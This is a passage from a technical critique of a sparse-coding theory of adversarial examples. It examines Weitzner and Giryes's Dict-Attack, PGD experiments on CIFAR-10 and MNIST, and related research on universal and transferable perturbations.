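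AutoAttack and PGD under an ℓ∞ budget generate attacks on the classifier. ConvLISTA then computes codes for the clean image, the attacked images and a copy with random noise of the same magnitude. These codes aren't exactly sparse, so the split into excess, missing and in-support error no longer applies. Instead, a scatter plot shows each coefficient's size in the clean code against how much it changes.

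Noise changed the coefficients by amounts within a fairly narrow range. Both attacks caused much larger changes, especially in coefficients that were small in the clean code. These small coefficients correspond to the excess atoms in the synthetic test. PGD and AutoAttack produced nearly the same pattern, so Weitzner and Giryes use only PGD in their later analyses.

The plot covers a single image, drawn at random from CIFAR-10. The reported p-value for the difference between attack and noise is very low, but a test across the coefficients of one image can't show how much the effect varies between images. The coefficients also aren't independent, since overlapping filters respond to the same pixels.

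A larger gap is that ConvLISTA is a neural network. In the synthetic test, the perturbation disturbed the codes from OMP and LASSO, which have no trained weights, but the image test includes no such coder. The attack might disturb ConvLISTA's codes simply because perturbations transfer between convolutional networks, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Weitzner and Giryes acknowledge that both networks are convolutional and leave the effect of architecture to future work. Running LASSO on the attacked images with the learned dictionary would be an easy way to test this.

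### Which atoms the attacks favour

To cover the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Weitzner and Giryes turn from the codes to the perturbations themselves. They compute an ℓ2 PGD perturbation for every image and scale it to length 1. For each atom Dᵢ, they add up the sizes of its inner products with all the perturbations δⱼ, then divide by the total for all atoms:

corrᵢ = Σⱼ |δⱼᵀDᵢ| / Σⱼ,ₖ |δⱼᵀDₖ|

The results add up to 1, so one can read corrᵢ as the probability that a perturbation "picks" atom i. (The printed formula lacks the absolute values, although the text calls for magnitudes. Without them, positive and negative inner products would cancel, and the measure would describe only the average perturbation.)

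The values formed a bell-shaped distribution for random noise but spread further in both directions for PGD, so the PGD perturbations were strongly aligned with some atoms and nearly perpendicular to others. Weitzner and Giryes found a similar pattern with a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of more realistic photographs. The tail reached about 1.2 on the plot's scale for PGD and about 0.45 for noise.

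They then test whether the favoured atoms form a fragile group. They draw 30 atoms at random from the 60 with the highest values, compute the singular values of the matrix of those atoms, and repeat this 50 times. They do the same with the 60 lowest atoms and with the whole dictionary. The singular values of groups drawn from the whole dictionary were close to 1, so their atoms were nearly perpendicular. Groups drawn from the lowest atoms were worse conditioned, meaning their singular values were more unequal, and groups drawn from the highest atoms were the worst conditioned. With a random Gaussian dictionary of the same size, the singular values didn't differ between the groups.

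Weitzner and Giryes's measurements don't establish their conclusion that PGD selects the worst directions in the data. The reasons follow from the definitions.

Pixel-by-pixel noise favours no atom, so its distribution must be narrow. Any perturbation with an uneven frequency spectrum will have a wider one. The wider spread for PGD perturbations therefore shows that they share some structure with the atoms, but not that this structure is related to fragility.

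A large inner product is also the wrong way to identify a weak direction, because the direction that most damages the exact code gives the smallest inner products, as with a single network layer. For the two atoms ten degrees apart, the measure would rank both near the top for a nearly harmless perturbation along d₁ + d₂ and near the bottom for a damaging one along d₂ − d₁. High values therefore show which atoms PGD pushes along, but not that it exploits the small differences between those atoms.

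Selection can also explain why the favoured atoms are badly conditioned. Atoms that align with the same direction tend to resemble one another. If 30 atoms of length 1 each have an inner product of 0.5 with some direction, the group's largest squared singular value is at least 7.5, although its average squared singular value is 1. The image-like structure of the perturbations could produce such a group whether or not the group's weak directions matter to the classifier.

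The convolutional dictionary may add to this effect, because its atoms presumably include copies of each filter at different positions, and neighbouring copies of a smooth filter overlap heavily. If each of its 64 filters counted as only one atom, the 60 highest and the 60 lowest would be almost the same set.

A direct measurement would avoid these problems. For each attacked image, one could take the atoms in its clean code, find the weakest directions of that group, and compare how much of the attack's energy and of the noise's energy lies along them. An orthogonal dictionary, such as a wavelet basis, would be a useful second check because all its singular values are 1, so it has no weak directions. If PGD perturbations still correlated more with some of its atoms than with others, the uneven correlations couldn't be evidence of fragility.

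### Whether the disturbed code causes the error

Even if better measurements confirmed that attacks on classifiers disrupt sparse codes far more than comparable noise does, the disruption might still be a side effect. The attack changes the pixels, which determine both the classifier's output and the code, so the two can change together without one causing the other.

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how far they can diverge. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for the activations inside another network and an encoder that turns each activation vector into a sparse code. Researchers use the dictionary's atoms, which they call features, to interpret what the network represents. The network itself doesn't use the code, just as WideResNet28 doesn't use ConvLISTA's code.

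Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked sparse codes in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by changing one token (a word or part of a word) in the input. They measured how many of the most active features stayed the same. In their main test, the attack cut this overlap to roughly 20–30%, while replacing a word with a synonym left it at 66–73%. The codes were therefore fairly unstable even without an attack, but the attack changed them much more.

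The language models' own activations changed far less. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations to detect a property of the text, such as positive sentiment or a harmful request. The attack raised the rate at which the classifiers missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 2. A sparse code can therefore change greatly while the information that another system uses from the same activations stays intact. This result shows that a change in the code doesn't always imply classification errors. It doesn't show that the inference fails for WideResNet28, because Li and colleagues attacked the code, whereas Weitzner and Giryes attacked the classifier.

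In an exploratory appendix, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) inserts sparse autoencoders into a vision transformer from the CLIP family, which learns to match images with text. The autoencoders, each with 49,152 features, encode the activations at one layer at a time, and the network continues from the reconstruction instead of the original activations.

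| Accuracy when the network continues from the sparse code | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The attacks had fooled the network on every image in the test, and they nearly always still fooled it when its activations were passed through the sparse code. The code therefore preserves enough of the attack to cause the error. But at the first three of these layers, it also preserves nearly everything the network needs to classify clean images, and any code that accurate would probably preserve enough of the attack to cause the error, whether or not it was sparse.

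*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which detects attacked images in a model that processes both images and text. It picks the 256 features that attacked images activate more than clean ones, and flags any new image that activates too many of them. Many of these features were the same for ordinary photographs and medical images. The attacks changed which features were active, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images.

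That resembles the pattern in the synthetic test, where wrong atoms entered the code. But the common signal seems to lie mostly in low-level image structure. When SAEgis used features selected with one attack to detect two others, it caught 83–98% of the attacked images at the first layer of the vision encoder, but only 28–58% at the layer that passes visual information to the language model. The paper suggests this is because fine textures and edges vary less between attacks than high-level changes do. If so, similar changes in sparse codes may reflect the texture of adversarial perturbations rather than weak directions in a dictionary. SAEgis compares attacked images with clean ones, so its results can't show whether other perturbations with the same texture would activate the same features.

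A simple experiment could separate a perturbation's texture from the error it causes. Running PGD to lower the loss instead of raising it produces a perturbation that makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. The gradients pass back through the same filters, so this perturbation should have a texture similar to an attack's, but it causes no mistake. If it disturbed the sparse code as much as an attack of the same norm, the size of the disturbance couldn't be what makes the classifier err. The weak directions might still matter, because a classifier sensitive to them could respond to both helpful and harmful changes.

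Testing whether an attack depends on the weak directions would require an intervention, such as removing the part of the attack that lies along them, scaling the rest back to the original norm and trying it on the classifier again. The control would be to remove an equally large part along other directions with similar spatial frequencies. If only the first removal made the attack fail, that would show that the attack depends on the weak directions. With Dict-Attack, Weitzner and Giryes instead start from a weak direction of the dictionary and test whether it is enough to fool a network.

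## Building an attack from the dictionary alone

Dict-Attack comes in two versions. The basic version needs only a dictionary, and Weitzner and Giryes use it against sparse coders. The classification version also needs a linear classifier trained on labelled images, and is the only version they test on image classifiers.

### The direction with the longest code

The idea came from the synthetic test with 500 random atoms in 250 dimensions. Instead of coding the perturbed signals, Weitzner and Giryes ran LASSO on the perturbations themselves. PGD perturbations had more non-zero coefficients than noise of the same norm, and larger ones. The energy of their codes, meaning the sum of the squared coefficients, averaged 0.976, against 0.782 for noise. Dict-Attack looks directly for the perturbation whose code has the most energy:

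maximise ‖α‖₂ subject to ‖Dα‖₂ ≤ ε

Here α is the code of the perturbation, and the perturbation itself is δ = Dα.

The singular value decomposition D = USVᵀ gives the published solution. It pairs each singular value σᵢ with a direction vᵢ among the codes and a direction uᵢ among the signals. A perturbation of length ε along uᵢ needs a code of length ε/σᵢ, which is longest where the singular value is smallest. The solution is

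δ = ε · u_min

where u_min is the left singular vector of the smallest singular value (its sign doesn't matter). No signal and no network appears in this formula, so the same perturbation serves for every signal and every coder.

### Codes that produce no perturbation

The codes that an overcomplete dictionary maps to zero, such as (1, 1, −√2) for the east, north and north-east atoms, form its null space. A dictionary with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions has a null space of at least 250 dimensions. A code in the null space doesn't change the signal, so it can be arbitrarily long and still meet any budget. The problem as written therefore has no solution, because ‖α‖₂ has no maximum.

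The published solution is correct only if α is restricted to the row space of D, which contains the codes perpendicular to the null space. Many codes reproduce a given perturbation δ exactly. The shortest is the one in the row space, D⁺δ, where D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D. With this restriction, Dict-Attack finds the perturbation whose shortest code is as long as possible.

The restriction also gives a guarantee that Weitzner and Giryes don't state. Suppose a coder receives x + δ and returns a code that reproduces it exactly. D maps the difference between that code and the true code of x to δ, so the difference is at least as long as the shortest code for δ. Dict-Attack therefore causes an error of at least ε/σ_min, for every signal and every exact coder. If the coder may leave a residual of length t, the guaranteed error falls to (ε − t)/σ_min, and the guarantee disappears once t reaches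 ε.

For a Gaussian dictionary of this size, random-matrix theory predicts singular values between about 0.41 and 2.41 (√2 ± 1). The shortest code for a perturbation along u_min therefore has an energy of about 5.8ε², compared with an average of about ε² over all directions. With ε = 0.3, an exact coder's squared error is at least 0.52 under Dict-Attack, while the minimum for noise averages 0.09. Sparse codes are longer than the shortest code, so the ratio between the actual errors may differ from 5.8. Even so, the LASSO codes of PGD perturbations had only 25% more energy than those of noise, which suggests that PGD stayed far from the worst direction.

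### Results on sparse coders

Dict-Attack caused a larger mean error than PGD on LISTA, OMP and LASSO. It did about equal damage to two LISTA networks with different weights, while PGD's perturbations were about 20% less effective on the second. Weitzner and Giryes conclude that Dict-Attack transfers better than PGD in sparse coding, although it uses one perturbation for all signals and PGD computes a new one for each.

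The comparison makes Dict-Attack look stronger than it is. Its perturbation lies within PGD's budget, so an optimal white-box attack on LISTA would do at least as much damage to every signal. Dict-Attack's win therefore shows that PGD fell short of the optimum, possibly because of its settings. The supplement gives PGD 40 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step has that length, PGD can move at most 0.4 from its starting point, less than the supplement's budget of 0.5. Weitzner and Giryes find the result unsurprising because LISTA learned to output the code, so PGD on LISTA approximates the problem that Dict-Attack solves directly.

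In this comparison, OMP and LASSO both stopped at an error tolerance set to LISTA's error on clean signals. The comparison did not include OMP limited to 50 atoms, the correct number, against which PGD did no more damage than noise. Dict-Attack would probably do less damage than noise against that version of OMP. The squared inner products of u_min with all 500 atoms add up to σ_min², about 0.17, compared with 2 for an average direction, so the perturbation should have little influence on which atoms OMP picks. If OMP picks the right 50, the squared error averages at most about 0.18ε², compared with 0.25ε² for noise.

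Dict-Attack thus exploits a weakness that comes from reproducing inputs accurately in an overcomplete dictionary, and requiring enough sparsity removes much of that weakness. The basic Dict-Attack perturbs the input along u_min, the direction with the smallest total squared inner product with the atoms. If attacks on classifiers resembled it, they would overlap with the atoms less than noise does.

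### Adding class labels

A classifier's output is a label, so a large change in the code matters only if it favours a wrong class. Weitzner and Giryes therefore train a linear classifier on the sparse codes. It has one weight vector wₖ for each class k and gives that class the score αᵀwₖ. For an image of true class c, the attack takes as its target the class i whose score comes closest to that of c, and then solves

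maximise αᵀ(wᵢ − w_c) subject to ‖Dα‖₂ ≤ ε

The solution depends only on the two classes, so all images with the same source and target share a perturbation. Ten classes form 90 such pairs, and Weitzner and Giryes solve the problem once for each. (The class with the closest score isn't always the easiest target. For linear scores, the perturbation needed is the gap between the two scores divided by how fast a perturbation can close it, and the second quantity differs between pairs.)

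As before, if g = wᵢ − w_c has any component in the null space, a code along that component can raise the objective without limit and without changing a pixel. For images, g almost certainly has such a component. If each of ConvLISTA's 64 filters has a copy at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, the code has 65,536 entries for 3,072 pixel values, so the null space takes up at least 95% of the code's dimensions.

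With α confined to the row space, α equals D⁺δ and the objective becomes gᵀD⁺δ. This is the inner product of δ with a fixed vector, so the best δ of length ε points along that vector:

δ = ε · (Dᵀ)⁺g / ‖(Dᵀ)⁺g‖₂

The matrix (Dᵀ)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D transpose. It divides the component of g along each vᵢ by σᵢ, so it magnifies the part of the class difference along weak directions. If g lies entirely along v_min, the formula gives ε · u_min up to sign, and the two versions of Dict-Attack coincide.

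The two atoms ten degrees apart illustrate the effect of the division. Suppose the classifier recognises class c by the coefficient of d₁ alone, so that g = (−1, 0). The obvious attack, a perturbation of length 0.1 along −d₁, lowers that coefficient by 0.1. The formula instead gives a perturbation perpendicular to d₂. At the same length, it lowers the coefficient of d₁ by 0.58 and raises that of d₂ by 0.57, in effect replacing more than half a unit of d₁ with the nearly identical d₂.

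A solver that started from α = 0 and stopped after one gradient step would return the obvious attack, a perturbation along Dg. This multiplies each component of g by σᵢ instead of dividing by it, so the perturbation would follow the dictionary's strong directions. Weitzner and Giryes give no closed form for the classification version and don't say how they handled the null space, so whether their image perturbations exploit weak directions depends on optimisation details the paper omits.

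### The same attack in pixel space

For linear coding, the dictionary drops out of the attack. If the code of x is D⁺x, then the score of class k is wₖᵀD⁺x. One can compute the same score directly from the pixels, as pₖᵀx with pₖ = (Dᵀ)⁺wₖ. In these terms, Dict-Attack becomes

δ = ε · (pᵢ − p_c) / ‖pᵢ − p_c‖₂

This is the standard ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier of pixels. It moves the image along the difference between the weights of the two classes.

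*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses the same reduction for defence. It studies linear classifiers on features Wx, where W is a fixed projection, and proves that a label can't change if its score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the length of the corresponding difference in pixel weights. When W is D⁺, the classification version of Dict-Attack is the perturbation that reaches this limit.

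Using the dictionary doesn't restrict the choice of linear attacks. If the atoms span all pixel directions, then for any pixel weights pₖ, setting wₖ = Dᵀpₖ makes the formula return exactly pₖ. Every linear classifier of pixels is therefore also a linear classifier of codes, and the dictionary can affect the attack only by affecting which weights training finds.

Sparse coding is nonlinear, so a linear classifier on codes can learn distinctions that a linear classifier on pixels can't. Dictionary atoms learned from photographs are also smooth, which may give smoother pixel weights. But the nonlinearity makes the derivation less exact. Weitzner and Giryes acknowledge that ConvLISTA is not linear and call their solution a good approximation.

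The approximation is least convincing along weak directions, because ConvLISTA takes only three ISTA steps. Without thresholding, t steps of ISTA recover a fraction 1 − (1 − σ²/L)ᵗ of a signal's component along a direction with singular value σ. For the Gaussian dictionary, with L just above the largest eigenvalue of 5.8, three steps recover only about 9% of the component along u_min. Training may speed this up, as it does for LISTA. If it doesn't, the classifier on ConvLISTA's codes hardly responds to the directions that D⁺ magnifies most.

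Goodfellow and colleagues had already predicted that this kind of attack would work on neural networks. They argued that networks behave so nearly linearly that easily computed perturbations derived from a linear model should damage them too. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation under an ℓ∞ constraint, and it raised the error of a model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Their explanation of why such attacks work on deeper networks doesn't involve a dictionary or a sparse code.

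### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Weitzner and Giryes tested the classification version of Dict-Attack on a ResNet18 trained on MNIST and on the WideResNet28 trained on CIFAR-10, without using either network to compute the perturbations. For comparison, they tested noise of equal norm and perturbations from two standard universal attacks run on the classifier of sparse codes. One of these attacks produces a single perturbation for all images, and the other produces one for each target class. Across a range of ℓ2 budgets, Dict-Attack lowered the accuracy of both networks more than either universal attack or noise did.

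The networks are therefore vulnerable to perturbations computed without any access to them, and one perturbation works on many images. Weitzner and Giryes say that the attack succeeds less often than the best existing ones. They built it to test a connection, so its weakness doesn't count against their theory. The attack does beat the universal attacks, but this is only weak evidence for the theory because those attacks use less information.

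Dict-Attack chooses from 90 perturbations based on the image's true class and likeliest wrong class. The targeted baseline has ten perturbations and the untargeted baseline has one. This difference matters a lot when scores are linear, because a fixed perturbation then changes each class's score by the same amount on every image. With two classes, a perturbation that turns 3s into 7s also makes 7s look more like 7s, so a single perturbation can fool at most one of the classes. Dict-Attack reverses the perturbation's sign for the other class. A targeted perturbation has a milder version of the problem because it has to compromise between nine source classes.

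The targeted attack was also a weak baseline, since it did less damage than noise on CIFAR-10. Weitzner and Giryes attribute this to CIFAR-10 networks being more sensitive to noise than MNIST networks, not to a weaker attack, but the baseline is weak under either explanation.

Labels also affected the CIFAR-10 dictionary, because Weitzner and Giryes fine-tuned it while training the linear classifier to make the classifier more accurate. The resulting atoms had to help separate the ten classes as well as reproduce the images, so they no longer reflect only the structure of natural photographs. The MNIST experiment avoids this problem because they finished the dictionary before training the classifier.

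No experiment tested the basic version of the attack, ε · u_min, on an image classifier. It is the only attack that uses the dictionary without labels, and the proposal implies that it should disturb classifiers as well as sparse coders.

### The missing control

One could test what the dictionary adds by training a linear classifier directly on the pixels and building 90 perturbations from it in the same way. If these lowered the networks' accuracy as much as Dict-Attack, the experiment would show that networks share weaknesses with linear classifiers, and sparsity would not be needed to explain the attack's success. Weitzner and Giryes don't report this comparison, but several earlier studies come close to doing half of it.

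Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear classifiers share adversarial directions even when the data have no sparse structure. Take a set of images xⱼ with labels yⱼ = ±1 that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The classifier with the widest margin has a weight vector of the form w* = Σⱼ aⱼyⱼxⱼ, with every aⱼ at least zero and Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ = 0. For any other linear classifier w·x + b that labels all the images correctly,

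w·w* = Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ(w·xⱼ + b) > 0

The bias b drops out because the aⱼyⱼ sum to zero, and yⱼ(w·xⱼ + b) is positive for every correctly labelled image. Moving along −w* therefore lowers every such classifier's score, and a long enough step changes the label of any positive image, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that this step is small. Charles and colleagues extend this to several classes, with one direction for each pair of classes, as in Dict-Attack. The direction is universal and transfers because of how the classes are arranged in the data, not because of a dictionary.

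In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) fooled networks with an even simpler construction. They moved every image along the difference between the average images of the classes, without training a source model. They tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s with an ℓ2 budget of 4.

| Target model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
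|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A person could still easily tell the correct labels, though some digits showed a faint trace of another digit. On all ten digits, with one perturbation per pair of classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. These budgets are large. An ℓ2 length of 4 is about eight times the 128/255 budget that Weitzner and Giryes use for PGD on images.

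Other linear attacks transferred poorly to networks. Charles and colleagues trained 50 networks and 50 linear support vector machines (SVMs, which look for a wide margin between classes), each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Perturbations made for the SVMs fooled other SVMs but fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found a similar imbalance with five kinds of source model. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, while a deep network misclassified 0.82% to 38.27% of altered digits, depending on the source model.

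Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, may explain why class averages worked better than SVMs. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared strongly and weakly regularised source models on handwritten 8s and 9s. For each learning algorithm tested, perturbations made for the strongly regularised model transferred better on average, even when the source model had only a fifth as much training data. The paper attributes this to regularised models learning smoother, more stable functions, which approximate the target better. The difference of class averages is an extreme case, because a linear classifier's weights for two equally common classes turn towards that difference as the penalty grows. The size of the perturbations doesn't explain the class averages' advantage, since Charles and colleagues tried ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.40, and changing every pixel of an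 MNIST digit by only 0.15 already gives an ℓ2 length of 4.2.

Dict-Attack may benefit from the same effect. A classifier restricted to smooth 7 × 7 filters could have smoother pixel weights than an SVM trained on raw pixels, and so transfer better, even if the dictionary's weak directions play no part. A fair control would use several pixel classifiers with different amounts of regularisation. If only a badly regularised one transferred worse than Dict-Attack, the dictionary would be acting only as a useful regulariser.

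Simple attacks sometimes transfer better than more refined ones, which could also help a linear attack transfer. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) computed perturbations on the network VGG16 and tested them on classical classifiers, including linear SVMs, whose only inputs were histograms of edge directions in CIFAR-10 images. FGSM, which takes a single step, did more damage than PGD to every classical classifier. The paper suggests that PGD's repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the source network. The classical classifiers used hand-designed features rather than a learned dictionary, but edge histograms and edge-like atoms respond to much the same structure in an image.

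Repeating the experiment with a random dictionary would remove the structure of natural images while keeping the number of atoms and the training procedure the same. Weitzner and Giryes used this kind of control for their correlation analysis but not for Dict-Attack. A sharper test would keep the learned dictionary and class weights, and compare perturbations along (Dᵀ)⁺g with perturbations of equal length along Dg. Both directions are computed from the same information about the images and labels, but (Dᵀ)⁺g magnifies the dictionary's weak directions and Dg suppresses them. If networks are vulnerable because of these weak directions, perturbations along (Dᵀ)⁺g should fool the networks more often.

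## Why one perturbation can work on many images

A strictly universal perturbation is the same for every image regardless of class, unlike the perturbations in the classification version of Dict-Attack. Several explanations for why universal perturbations exist predate the sparse-coding one, and they differ on where the shared weakness lies.

### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with v = 0 and go through a set of sample images one at a time. If v already changes the network's label for an image x, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra step Δv that carries x + v across a decision boundary, a surface where the two highest-scoring labels are tied. It adds this step to v and projects the result back to the budget:

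v ← Π(v + Δv)

The algorithm makes several passes over the images and stops once v changes the labels of a target share of them. It is not guaranteed to reach that target. If each image needed an unrelated step, the projection would keep undoing earlier progress.

With 10,000 sample images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, v changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images across six networks. With only 500 sample images, it still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels, even though at least half of the 1,000 classes had no sample image.

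Shuffling the sample images produced different perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. This variety makes it hard to defend a network by retraining it. Retraining the network VGG-F on images with ten such perturbations lowered the success rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round the rate was 80.0%. The perturbations also made the network assign most images to a few "dominant" labels, which the algorithm had not chosen in advance.

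Universal attacks now also target models other than classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) attacks Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. A single perturbation lowered the cosine similarity between the model's internal encodings of the clean and perturbed images to 0.40, compared with 0.55 for two random images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) targets the CLIP family of image-text models and aims for one perturbation that works across images, datasets, models and tasks.

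### Decision boundaries with shared directions

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the boundary's normal near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled these normals to length 1 for many images and computed the singular values of the matrix they form. These fell much faster than they do for random vectors, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed 38% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with 10% for random vectors from the whole space.

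In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem based on this observation. Suppose every r(x) has length 1 and lies in a subspace of m dimensions, and the boundaries are flat near the images. A random unit vector in the subspace typically has an inner product of about 1/√m with each r(x), so stretching it to length about √m moves many images to the boundary. The theorem guarantees a vector v of length at most √(em)/δ, where e is about 2.718, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1.

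The theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain the perturbations people find. On ImageNet, random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change a typical label, which implies that r(x) has a length of about 50. The universal perturbation that changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels had a length of 2,000, about 40 times that of r(x). For m = 100 and the same success rate, the theorem guarantees only a vector 110 times as long as r(x). The theorem also allows the attacker to reverse the vector's sign for some images, whereas a universal perturbation must be added with the same sign to every image.

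The paper's second theorem covers curved boundaries. If the boundary bends around an image, even a perturbation perpendicular to r(x), which would never cross a flat boundary, will cross it. When r(x) has length 1 and the curvature is κ, the perturbation crosses at a distance of roughly 1/√κ. To find directions in which boundaries bend around many images, the researchers averaged the boundary's second derivatives over 100 CIFAR-10 images for the small network LeNet. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. The image-by-image algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to change about as many. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer.

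Because almost any vector in the curved subspace works, the theory also explains why universal perturbations are varied and why retraining fails. However, it describes a network after training. It does not explain why training bends the boundaries in the same directions for different images, though a shared dictionary could be the reason.

### Singular vectors of a network layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked inside the network instead of at its boundaries. For a small perturbation δ, the output of a hidden layer changes by about J(x)δ, where the Jacobian J(x) contains the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixel values. They looked for the δ that changes the layer most over a batch of images:

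maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖_p = ε

With p = q = 2, the solution is the strongest singular direction of the matrix made by stacking the Jacobians. They instead used p = ∞ and q = 10. For 64 images and an early layer of the network VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that multiplies vectors by the matrix without storing it.

The method uses no labels. At a budget of 10/255, perturbations computed from 64 images changed 60% of VGG-19's predictions on 50,000 images, 52% of VGG-16's and 44% of ResNet50's. Disturbing a layer more didn't always fool the network more often. In VGG-19, perturbations targeting a layer with a singular value of 3,064 changed 52% of predictions, while those targeting an earlier layer with a value of 785 changed 60%. Singular values of different layers are on different scales, but the result suggests that later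 layers' response to the disturbance also matters.

How these singular vectors relate to a dictionary depends on what the layer computes. If it computed the shortest exact code, D⁺x, the attack would be u_min, as in the basic version of Dict-Attack. If it multiplied the image by Dᵀ instead, the attack would follow the dictionary's strongest direction. The perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets found look much like images that strongly activate edge-detecting neurons, which fits Dᵀ better. This resemblance isn't conclusive, because the difference between two similar edges can also look like an edge.

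In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets restricted the perturbation to 5% of the pixels. After each step, their algorithm keeps only the largest entries and sets the others to zero. It used 256 images to compute each perturbation.

| Network | Labels changed, 5% of pixels | Labels changed, all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
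| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The comparison is uneven because the sparse attack could change a pixel by its full range, while the dense attack could change it by only 10/255. At those limits, the sparse perturbation's ℓ2 norm is several times that of the dense one.

The shapes of the perturbations are more informative. ViT, a vision transformer, cuts each image into square patches before processing it, and its perturbation formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between patches. The EfficientNets' perturbations looked more like white noise. All the networks classify the same kind of photographs, so a dictionary of natural images can't by itself explain a grid that matches one network's patches.

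### Directions that networks use to recognise classes

The dominant labels suggest that universal perturbations carry evidence for particular classes. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested this by moving images along strongly curved directions of the boundary between one class and all the others. For a CIFAR-10 network, one such direction turned images of other classes into "frogs". A deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes, for instance, became a frog. Plotting the frog score against the distance moved gave curves of nearly the same shape for most images, merely shifted up or down. The score is thus approximately a sum

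F(x) ≈ G(s) + H(x⊥)

where s is the image's component along the direction and x⊥ is the rest of the image. If this holds, a change in s has the same effect on the score whatever else the picture contains.

Networks also use these directions for ordinary classification. When Jetley and colleagues projected images onto a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, the networks often kept much of their accuracy, whereas the flattest directions were of little use. Removing the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Shrinking images to 100 × 100 pixels and enlarging them back cut the success rate of existing attacks on AlexNet from 100% to 41.65%, but also lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Making the same perturbations ten times as large raised their success rate to 88.30%.

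One measurement by Jetley and colleagues fits poorly with the sparse-coding explanation. When they confined an attack on MNIST and CIFAR images to different subspaces, it needed the smallest perturbations in the subspaces that contained most of the images' energy. A dictionary's weak directions should contain little of that energy. If all atoms appear equally often and their coefficients are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the variance of the images along the singular direction uᵢ is proportional to σᵢ², so images vary least along u_min. Real coefficients don't meet these conditions exactly, and Jetley and colleagues didn't measure the weak directions of a learned dictionary, but their result suggests that attacks are most effective along the strong directions of the data.

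Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, treat universal perturbations as features in themselves. They gave VGG19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, then compared the network's scores for all 1,000 labels. With a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated closely with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image. With an image-specific perturbation, the scores for the sum still resembled those for the image, even though the top label had changed, and the perturbation alone behaved like noise.

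If images act only as background for a universal perturbation, an attacker shouldn't need images from the network's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that targeted universal perturbations built from an unrelated set of images worked about as well as those built from the training data.

However, a perturbation can resemble a feature to the network without carrying information that helps to classify photographs. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations give another model much less signal for learning to generalise than image-specific ones do. The two kinds may therefore need different explanations. Weitzner and Giryes's finding that attacks favour certain atoms comes from perturbations computed separately for each image, so it is only indirect evidence about universal ones.

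### One dictionary, many supports

Weitzner and Giryes attribute universality to the dictionary that all images share. This explanation works for a coder that must reproduce every input exactly and may use any atom, because u_min then damages every code. But for a coder that finds the correct support S, the worst perturbation δ lies along the weakest singular direction of D_S, the matrix of the atoms in S. That direction depends on the image because S does.

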